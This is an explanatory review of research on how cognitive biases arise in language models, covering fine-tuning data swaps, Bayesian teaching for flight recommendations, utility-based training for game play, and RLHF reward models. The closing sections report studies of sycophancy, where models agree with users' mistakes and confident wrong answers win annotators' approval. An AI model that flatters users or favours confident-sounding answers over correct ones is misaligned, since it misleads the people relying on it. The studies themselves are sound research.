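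Scores for the certainty effect and belief bias rose in all three families, although T5's rise in the certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results are mixed, partly because of how the score works. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly increase that preference.

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning introduces these biases or amplifies them, and left open where they come from. The base models' low bias scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. In the decoy test, DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, so its scores are a poor measure of how it weighs price against quality. The base models also tended to respond with more questions instead of an answer, so Itzhak and colleagues compared the probability of each possible answer as a continuation. They let the tuned models write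 their answers. Among the GPT models, belief bias rose together with accuracy at judging arguments, which makes sense if a model has to be able to judge arguments before a believable conclusion can mislead it.

One result suggests that fine-tuning was not needed to give Mistral a preference for sure winnings. Itzhak and colleagues showed the base version a few examples of the question format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. Its certainty score, which measures this preference, rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's 0.29 without examples. The shirt example doesn't teach a preference for sure winnings, so the base model probably already had it. However, the other base models' scores stayed low when they were shown examples.

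### Swapping the fine-tuning data

To find out where the biases come from, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, distinguished latent bias from observed bias. Latent bias is a pattern of behaviour that a model acquires in pretraining, whether or not it shows. Observed bias is what appears in the model's answers. A bias score can measure only observed bias, so latent bias is a hypothesis about what lies behind the scores.

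Their experiment needed two base models that end up with different biases after fine-tuning. They chose OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, whose developers had published the models and the fine-tuning data. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a single question-and-answer format. The fine-tuned models had opposite belief biases on valid arguments (−0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5).

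Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each base model on its own data and on the other's. Models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases if the biases come from that data. If the biases come from the base model instead, they should be similar in models with the same base, whatever the fine-tuning data. They scored every model on 32 biases: the 30 from Malberg and colleagues, the certainty effect, and belief bias on valid arguments.

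Fine-tuning results also depend partly on chance, because a random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Itzhak and colleagues therefore ran each of the four combinations with three seeds, which gave 12 models. Some scores varied widely between seeds. OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Averages over the three seeds were steadier, and they correlated with the scores of the developers' own finished models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

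To compare whole patterns of bias, you can treat a model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases lie close together. The **silhouette score** then measures how well a proposed grouping fits the points. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the other models in its group and *b* its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette is

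(*b* − *a*) / (larger of *a* and *b*),

and the score for the grouping is the average over all models. It is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, about 0 if models are no closer to their own group than to the other, and negative if they are closer to the other.

Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. When Itzhak and colleagues shuffled the labels 100 times, the grouping by base model beat at least 95% of the shuffles, but the grouping by fine-tuning data did not. They also compared the models in more detail, with a separate score for each of 200 scenarios per bias. The base model still mattered more (0.066 versus 0.034), but this time both groupings did better than chance, so the fine-tuning data also affected the biases.

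These scores are low. A silhouette of 0.104 means the two groups overlap heavily. On average, models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base, and models with different fine-tuning data were 4% further apart than models with the same data.

The pattern is uneven across individual biases. The first four columns of figures below are averages over three seeds, and the last two are for the developers' own finished models. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because you own it.

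| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan | Original OLMo | Original Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

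Belief bias is the strongest evidence that biases come from pretraining, because its direction depended on the base model and hardly at all on the fine-tuning data. The evidence from framing is less clear than it first appears, because T5 scores higher than OLMo among the original models. Changing the fine-tuning data made a large difference to OLMo's endowment effect.

The original Flan-T5 also scored 0.50 for belief bias, but T5 scored only 0.10 when Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned it on Flan. To save money, they used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters. Most of the original model's belief bias therefore depended on how it was fine-tuned, even with the same base model and data source.

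### What "planted in pretraining" can mean

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning makes only minor adjustments. The swap supports the weaker claim that the choice of base model affects which biases appear after fine-tuning, and sometimes their direction, more than the choice between these two datasets does.

The swap does not show that the base models were already biased. Before fine-tuning, T5 scored −0.03 for belief bias on valid arguments and OLMo scored 0.04, but these low scores may only mean that the models could not do the task. On MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, OLMo got 28.6% right and T5 got 23.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model performing at that level could have a latent bias that doesn't appear in its answers, or no bias at all. The base models may also have been unbiased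 but responded differently to the same fine-tuning, for example because one of them learned to follow arguments better.

The experiment also doesn't show that models copy their biases from human writing, although Song and colleagues cite it for that claim. T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture as well as in their pretraining text, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. Testing the effect of the text alone would require pretraining the same network on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

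The swap also provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning can remove a bias. Flan and Tulu-2 are general-purpose datasets, and neither was designed to correct belief bias or framing effects. Fine-tuning that targets a bias might remove it even if fine-tuning on these datasets does not.

Itzhak and colleagues checked their result on six models that other groups had made by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by fine-tuning data, which agrees with the main experiment. These models were fully fine-tuned, so the lower-compute method used in the main experiment cannot explain the result. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if grouping by base model fits best, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

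### Evidence from newer models

All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The newer studies do not repeat the swap. Most compare versions of one model saved after successive training stages, which shows when a bias appears but not whether different data would have prevented it.

Two studies by overlapping teams, published three months apart, show how much the findings depend on testing base models fairly. In both, the researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". Following the hint is not one of Kahneman and Tversky's classic biases, although it resembles anchoring.

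*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models from five families. The base version of Llama 3.1 switched to the wrong option 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. Three other families showed a similar gap, but the base version of Qwen 2.5 switched more often than the tuned one. The paper concluded that the tendency to switch comes largely from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

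Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, reached a different conclusion. They found that most base models rarely answer correctly when a question is formatted as a chat, so they have few correct answers to abandon. When the same questions came as plain text, the base models often followed the cues. On that fairer comparison, tuning made four of six models less likely to follow the cues. It made one, OLMo-2, more likely to do so, raising the rate from 33% to 43%, but the increase was not significant when the researchers scored the written answers.

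They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant at work, none of which contained a misleading cue. They tested it on questions where a tuned model follows the misleading cue. In chat format, the new model followed the cue in 86% to 94% of cases, compared with 80% for a model trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on just 200 examples of computer code had much the same effect. Without any fine-tuning, placing eight ordinary chat exchanges before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%.

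These examples could hardly have taught the model to defer to users, so the tendency was probably already latent. The researchers also identified a few attention heads, components that draw information from earlier in the text, on which the effect largely depends. When they gave a tuned model the base model's settings for these heads, it followed the cues as often as before, so fine-tuning had not created the behaviour by changing those settings.

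Later training still affected the cue's influence. In 12 of 13 comparisons, the cue had more influence after the final stage of reinforcement learning than before it. Its influence also depended on how the model was tuned. The cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 than in the Tulu 3 model, which starts from the same base.

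*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in how models make arbitrary choices, based on 4,442 requests for such choices. When asked for a random popular butterfly, a version of Olmo 3 said "Monarch" every time, and it usually gave the same answer when the question was about decorating a birthday invitation. Vo and colleagues call such a preference deep. When asked for a random number, the model said 42 in 73% of cases, but in only 13% when the question came up in everyday situations such as a raffle, a preference they call shallow.

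The table shows how common each kind was after each stage of training for the 7B version of Olmo 3.

| Stage | Deep (% of requests) | Shallow (% of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| Final stage (RLVR) | 12.6 | 38.9 |

Most of the deep preferences come from pretraining, while shallow ones became more numerous during post-training. The deeper a preference was after supervised fine-tuning, the more likely it was to match the base model's favourite answer, with 62% of the deepest matching and 21% of the shallowest. These preferences, such as naming the same butterfly every time, are not reasoning errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about cognitive biases. Still, they suggest that a bias score based on one wording may overstate how much fine-tuning has changed a model, because much of what fine-tuning adds disappears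 when the wording changes.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports how Olmo 3 models choose between gambles after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after the final reinforcement learning. Neither of the two later stages changed the choices systematically. By contrast, the certainty effect rose from 0.24 in DaVinci-002 to 0.67 in DaVinci-003, which Itzhak and colleagues attributed to RLHF. OpenAI never published the details of how those two models differed, so the older result is weaker evidence about RLHF than it appears. But the Olmo comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it cannot show what that stage or pretraining contributed.

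Fine-tuning data can also create a bias that the base model did not show. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracks a bias towards harmless options through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias stayed flat from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, then jumped during direct preference optimisation. OLMo 3 32B Think, a sister model trained for reasoning, went through the same stages but stayed close to the base model throughout. The likely explanation is that the preference data ranked chat responses for the Instruct model but contrasted stronger and weaker answers to reasoning tasks for the Think model. Favouring harmless options is a value developers may well want rather than a reasoning error, but the result shows that the choice of preference data can decide whether a bias appears.

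## Training on the answers of an ideal reasoner

People's worked answers can carry their mistakes into a model, so designers can take the answers from a formula instead. They pick a problem with an exact solution in probability theory or decision theory, write a program that computes the solution, and fine-tune the model to imitate the program. This avoids relying on annotators' judgements, which could be biased, but the designers still choose the problem, the formula and its assumptions.

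### What imitation rewards

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with an unusual teacher. The model reads a prompt x and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer. Suppose the teacher's answer is "Flight 2" and the model is certain of everything except the number. If it gives "2" a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. If it gives "2" a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11.

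This is why a model learns wrong answers as readily as right ones. The loss is still 0.11 if Flight 3 was the right choice. If a teacher answers the same question differently at different times, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the teacher gives each answer. A teacher who is wrong 30% of the time therefore trains the model to give the wrong answer a probability of 30%.

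### A teacher that applies Bayes' rule

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, describes the best-known attempt to use an ideal teacher. The researchers wanted models to follow probability theory rather than reproduce people's departures from it.

In Qiu and colleagues' task, the model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller and has five rounds to work out the traveller's preferences. In each round, it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The traveller then reveals which flight they wanted, but not why. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights.

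A user's preferences are four weights, one per feature, and each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight means that the user likes low values, such as a low price. With every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the user's score for a flight is

score = w₁ × departure + w₂ × duration + w₃ × stops + w₄ × price.

A user with weights of −1 for price, −0.5 for duration and zero for the rest would give a score of −0.5 to a flight with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.6. The user always picks the flight with the highest score. There are 625 possible sets of weights, or 624 without the set in which every weight is zero.

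The teacher starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and updates after each choice with Bayes' rule:

P(weights | choice) = P(choice | weights) × P(weights) / P(choice).

To see one update, suppose that only two kinds of user exist, each with a probability of 50%. A thrifty user cares only about a low price, and a hurried user only about a short flight. The options are:

- Flight 1: 10 hours 15 minutes, two stops, $100
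- Flight 2: 4 hours 24 minutes, no stops, $750
- Flight 3: 7 hours 13 minutes, one stop, $370

The teacher recommends the flight with the highest expected score. Because scores are linear, it can simply average the candidates' weights, which here gives −0.5 for price and −0.5 for duration. Flight 1 comes out best, since it is by far the cheapest and of only middling length on the task's scale, which runs from 30 minutes to 20 hours. But the user picks Flight 2. A hurried user would certainly do that and a thrifty user never would, so

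P(hurried | Flight 2) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The teacher's recommendation was wrong, although it was the best one available at the time. From now on, the teacher will recommend the shortest flight.

One choice leaves much more uncertainty about the user when there are 624 candidates. It rules out the candidates who would have chosen a different flight, and the rest remain equally likely. The teacher's recommendations match the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

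Small language models did far worse before training. After five rounds, the 9B version of Google's Gemma 2 was right 37% of the time, against 33% for guessing, and had not improved since the first round. Qiu and colleagues also recruited 720 people to play the assistant. These people's accuracy rose from 39% to 47%, so a model trained on their recommendations would have learned from much less accurate answers than the program's.

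### Why good guesses taught more than true answers

Instead of copying the teacher's guesses, a model can train on the flights that users really wanted. Qiu and colleagues tried both methods, using 6,240 five-round conversations for each. In one set, the assistant always recommends the user's favourite, as if it already knew their preferences. In the other, it makes the Bayesian teacher's best guess, which is often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds. The models trained only on flights.

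| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | True answers | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Teacher's guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | True answers | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Teacher's guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | True answers | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Teacher's guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

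Models trained on the teacher's guesses, some of which were wrong, did better every time than models trained on the true answers. This is probably because the true answer in an early round depends on facts about the user that aren't in the conversation yet. Two conversations can be identical up to that point and have different true answers because the users differ. The teacher's guess depends only on what the assistant has seen, so the model can learn to reproduce it.

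In theory, given enough data, training on true answers should produce much the same model as training on the teacher's guesses. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real chances of each choice, which Bayes' rule computes. The teacher's guesses already draw on that calculation, so the model doesn't have to infer the probabilities from the true answers. But a shortage of data may not fully explain why true answers work less well, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more examples.

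They did rule out the possibility that wrong answers help simply by making the training data less predictable. When they replaced 40% of the true answers (roughly the teacher's error rate) with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45% on flights.

### Whether the model learned the reasoning or only the answers

A model could match the teacher's recommendations through a shortcut unrelated to Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of Bayesian reasoning inside the same fine-tuned models. Their main results are for Gemma.

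They first measured how often each model picked the flight that the teacher would have picked, whether or not the user wanted it. The model trained on the teacher's guesses did so 84% of the time and the model trained on true answers 69%, where chance would give 33%. When the model trained on guesses disagreed with the teacher, it gave the teacher's last choice an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the model trained on true answers.

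Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the models contain beliefs about the user, meaning probability distributions over the user's possible weights. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to the numbers inside a network, to predict the teacher's probabilities after four rounds. They measured the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. It was 0.25 for the model trained on guesses and 0.40 for the model trained on true answers. Giving every weight the same probability would score between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the feature, so both models had picked up a good deal about the user.

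Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether changing the model's internal state changed its recommendations. They averaged the internal states from the 500 conversations in which the teacher was most confident of, say, a preference for long flights, and blended the result into the model's internal state during other conversations. If the model bases its recommendations on the belief, they should change in the cases where the teacher's would change and stay the same in the others. The score averages the success rates on these two kinds of cases, so a model whose recommendations never change gets 0.5. The model trained on guesses scored 0.77 and the one trained on true answers 0.52. Transplanting beliefs from the first model into the second raised the second's score only to 0.61, which suggests that the second model had worse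 beliefs and also made less use of them.

Another test supports the same conclusion. A program read each model's beliefs through the probes and computed the best flight from them. This raised agreement with the teacher by only 0.02 for the model trained on guesses but by 0.09 for the model trained on true answers, so the second model had worked out more about its users than its recommendations showed.

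This is fairly good evidence that Gemma learned some of the reasoning along with the answers, although Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the settings for the transplants to suit the model trained on guesses, which may exaggerate how well it did. The findings don't generalise well to other models. The results were similar but weaker for Llama. In Qwen, changing the belief had almost no effect on the recommendations, and the program improved on both versions by about the same amount.

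### How far the skill transfers

The hotel and shopping results in the table are the main evidence that the models learned something more general than how to recommend flights. The shopping task, which is the harder test, uses real product descriptions, and a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. A Bayesian teacher for this task would be hard to write because there is no short list of everything a shopper could want. Models trained on the Bayesian teacher's guesses about flights still reached 69% to 73% on shopping, compared with 81% to 84% for models trained directly on it.

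But all three tasks ask the model to infer someone's taste from their choices. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. Their Bayesian teacher also chooses which question to ask next, based on which answer would reduce its uncertainty most. They trained an 8B Llama model to imitate it on three puzzles: identifying hidden logic circuits, recommending films and guessing a secret word. After training, the model solved 93% of the circuit puzzles, up from none, and needed 3.4 attempts per word, down from 32. However, when they left one puzzle out of the training, the model improved little on it. The skill that transfers may therefore be closer to inferring a customer's preferences than to probabilistic reasoning in general.

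Li and colleagues also found that replacing their approximate Bayesian teacher with a more exact one did not consistently produce a better student. Replacing the approximate teacher with a 70B language model produced clearly worse students.

Newer models may not need this training to apply Bayes' rule. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on a guessing game about animals and on classifying invented proteins from simulated experiments. Models that answered without first reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models computed the exact probabilities in the simpler protein problems and, when they could write and run code, came close in problems with no exact solution. These tests put the starting probabilities in the prompt, where anyone can read and change them, whereas fine-tuning builds them into the model's parameters.

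### What the teacher takes for granted

Bayes' rule is used to calculate a new probability from a starting probability and a likelihood, but it doesn't determine either of those inputs. In the flight task, Qiu and colleagues set them by assuming that users have fixed, linear preferences and always choose their best option, and that all 624 kinds of user are equally common. The researchers describe these simulated users as highly simplified.

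Linear functions can't describe the preferences of some ordinary travellers. None of the 624 accurately describes someone who likes to leave around noon, because a weight on departure time can only favour the earliest or the latest flight. The same is true of someone who doesn't mind the price of a ticket as long as it is under $500.

The assumption that users never slip has more dramatic effects. If a thrifty user once picks an expensive flight by accident, the teacher rules out the true preference for good, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. A more forgiving teacher might assume that users pick their best flight 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. In the earlier example, it would have concluded that

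P(hurried | Flight 2) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.89.

Both teachers apply Bayes' rule correctly. They differ only in what they assume about people.

Tsvilodub and colleagues measured what happens when the assumption fails by making some of the user's choices random. The teacher's fifth-round recommendations matched the user's real preference 81% of the time with no random choices, 68% with one, and 42% with three. One random choice did not significantly change how often the fine-tuned models agreed with the teacher, but three reduced it. Even a model that always agreed with the teacher would match the user's preference in the fifth round only 42% of the time with three random choices.

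Qiu and colleagues varied how often users chose something other than their best flight. When users did so between 10% and 60% of the time, the Gemma model trained on the teacher's guesses was more accurate than the teacher. The researchers attribute this to the language model's greater tolerance of noise. The student had evidently not copied the teacher's all-or-nothing way of ruling out preferences, and this helped it with inconsistent users.

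Real users are inconsistent by this measure. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to rate their preferences for each feature and then choose flights in five rounds. Their choices matched their ratings 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Some mismatches were probably careless, and others may have been sensible choices that a linear formula can't represent. The experiment doesn't separate the two. The teacher and all the models did worse with these people than the teacher and its students had done with simulated users, but the students again beat the teacher.

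Another problem is that the teacher assumes all kinds of user are equally common. It gives a preference for long, expensive flights the same starting probability as a preference for short, cheap ones. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work, describes untrained models as falling back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That is a mistake by the teacher's standard, but most of the 500 people did prefer cheap flights, and the untrained models did well with them from the start. When Qiu and colleagues removed the inconsistency by computing each person's choices from their ratings, untrained Gemma was the most accurate model before any feedback. It then got worse over the rounds, while the model trained on the teacher's guesses improved and overtook it.

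So the training seems to have given the model the ability to learn from feedback, but replaced its fairly accurate expectation about people with a neutral one. Overall, this helps an unusual customer but hurts a typical customer who books only once.

A further experiment shows that the teacher's starting assumptions affect the student. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on three versions of the teacher and tested each student on the evenly spread simulated users. The neutral teacher's student was right 76% of the time. The student was right 71% of the time when the teacher started from Gemma's own expectations about travellers, and 66% when it started from the opposite expectations. Untrained Gemma was right 37% of the time, so most of the benefit came from learning to update. However, the designers' choice of starting assumptions about users made a difference of up to ten points.

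### The same method with a different standard

Few people who accept the flight task's assumptions would dispute its right answer. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, applied the method to a question where the standard for a right answer is a matter of values. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on only 400 examples each, one to act out of self-interest and the other to act morally. A program calculated the answer to each example from a utility function, so no annotator had to decide what was rational or moral.

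The examples are versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. In one, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other gets 90. The model has to say what it would do in either position.

For the self-interested version, the program maximises the model's own expected points. A second player does better by defecting whatever the first has done, since 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. For the first player, the program assumes that 28% of opponents will return cooperation and 11% will cooperate even after a defection. The expected points are

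cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16
defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72.

The training answer is therefore to cooperate when moving first and to defect when moving second.

The moral version is based on Kant's idea that you should act only on rules you could want everyone to follow. Its utility function gives equal weight to the model's own expected points and the points it would get if its opponent followed the same strategy. In this game, that changes the second player's answer. Exploiting a cooperative opponent gives 51.2 expected points and returning the cooperation gives 49.7, averaged over both positions. But if everyone exploited cooperation, the average would be 62, and if everyone returned it, 81. Averaging the two scores for each strategy gives 56.6 for exploiting and 65.3 for returning, so the moral answer is to cooperate.

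Both calculations are correct, and the loss rewards the model for reproducing whichever one is in the training data. Lu and colleagues tested the models on six such games. The self-interested version never returned cooperation, while the moral version returned it 89% of the time. The original GPT-4o returned it 98% of the time, almost regardless of the payoffs.

The training also affected answers to questions unrelated to the game. Lu and colleagues asked how willing each model would be, from 0 to 100, to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The self-interested version averaged 87.5 when the other passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The moral version gave about 66 in both cases. The researchers also simulated a market in which the competitive price was 1.47 and a monopolist would charge 1.93. When instructions stressed long-term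 profit, two self-interested models charged an average of 1.73 and two moral ones charged 1.64. The market results come from three runs per pairing, so the difference may not be reliable, but the answers about cars suggest that a few hundred examples about one game can influence choices the designers never specified.

These examples still reflected people's judgements. Lu and colleagues describe the assumed cooperation rates as those of the participants in an earlier experiment, but the figures match what those participants expected of each other. They expected 11% to cooperate after a defection, while only 6% did.

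The self-interested model also learned to cooperate on the first move every time in all six games, although its utility function does not support this. In one game, each player gets 45 points if both cooperate and 15 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 10. Based on the model's stated predictions about its opponent, cooperating was worth about 27 points and defecting about 50.

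Lu and colleagues suspect that this came from how they selected the games. To distinguish self-interest from motives such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, they filled 80% of the training set with games in which these motives lead to different answers. In many of these games, a self-interested first player should cooperate. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate when it moves first, even though every answer in the training set was correct.

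## Training on human preference judgements

Designers can calculate the training answers for some problems, but no formula gives the best reply to most of what people ask a chatbot. Developers therefore use RLHF, which relies on annotators' choices between answers. If most annotators pick the wrong answer to a question, the model is trained to give that answer.

### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual assumption about how people choose between two answers, A and B, is

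P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B))),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer. The constant β (beta) stands for the assumed reliability of the judge. If A scores one point more than B, a judge with a β of 5 picks A 99% of the time, a judge with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a judge with a β of 0.1 does little better than toss a coin, at 52%. Developers typically use one fixed β for all annotators and all questions, according to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

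Training uses the formula in reverse. The choices are known and the scores are not, so training looks for the scores that make the choices most probable. The loss for one judgement is

−log logistic(β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

Suppose annotators compare two answers to the Linda problem, and three judgements in four favour the wrong one, that she is more likely to be a feminist bank clerk than a bank clerk. With β at 1, the loss is lowest when the formula predicts exactly what the annotators did:

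logistic(r(wrong) − r(right)) = 0.75,

which gives r(wrong) − r(right) = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The reward model now scores the wrong answer 1.10 higher.

The reward model has summarised the judgements correctly, but its formula allows only for judges who make mistakes at random, not for judges whose mistakes mostly go in the same direction. Random mistakes can pull a vote towards 50:50 but never past it, so under this formula the majority's answer always gets the higher score. Assuming that everyone is less reliable, with β at 0.5, increases the wrong answer's lead to 2.20, because it takes a bigger difference in quality to make unreliable judges agree three to one.

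The next stage can make the error more common than it was among the annotators. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result that ideal training against a reward model changes the probability of each answer to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(s × r),

where s is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. A lead of ln 3 therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 3ˢ. If the language model originally gave each answer half the time, it will give the wrong one 75% of the time when s is 1, 90% when s is 2, and 99% when s is 4. Imitating the annotators, as in supervised fine-tuning, would stop at about 75%. A model that already knows the answer is better protected. If it starts out giving the wrong answer 1% of the time, training with s at 1 raises this only to 3%.

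### What annotators reward besides correct answers

The Linda votes are a made-up example, but researchers have looked for similar errors in real preference data. Most of this work is about **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

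They also had crowd-workers without internet access compare two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions, one explaining why the misconception was wrong and the other arguing for it persuasively. The crowd-workers usually preferred the correct answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive false answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The misconceptions belonged to an imaginary user, so the crowd-workers who chose the false answer weren't being flattered and seem to have been persuaded by good writing.

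The 2023 analysis of preference data did not separate sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta did so for three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which annotators preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

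| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

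The overall preference for agreement is small, and part of it is a preference for answers that agree with valid claims. This weakens the popular explanation that models flatter people because annotators like flattery. But users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions, clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model that agreement in general earns reward, though they did not test this by training models on the data.

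Reward models trained on human preference judgements sometimes score responses that agree with a user's mistake above responses that correct it. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When the researchers drew several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

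A user's opinion can be evidence, so it can be hard to tell when a model has agreed too much. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by asking a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed person's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. Suppose the answers are 60%, 70% and 85%. The first rise may be a sensible response to information, but the second depends only on who holds the opinion, so *BASIL* counts it as sycophancy. The paper reports such shifts in forecasts of how conversations would end and in judgements about morality and culture. If a model normally gives evidence too little weight, sycophancy can bring its answer closer to what Bayes' rule requires, though for the wrong reason.

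**Confident tone** may be a more direct threat to reasoning, since it can hide mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to write either assertively or cautiously and asked crowd-workers to mark factual errors. They also checked 300 examples more carefully themselves. The crowd-workers missed errors in general, and missed more in assertive text. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers in the models' normal style, but the crowd-workers thought they contained more.

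Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the tone misled annotators. The errors they missed are stronger evidence that it did. In a related analysis, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did, so training a model on those ratings would reward answering more than being right.

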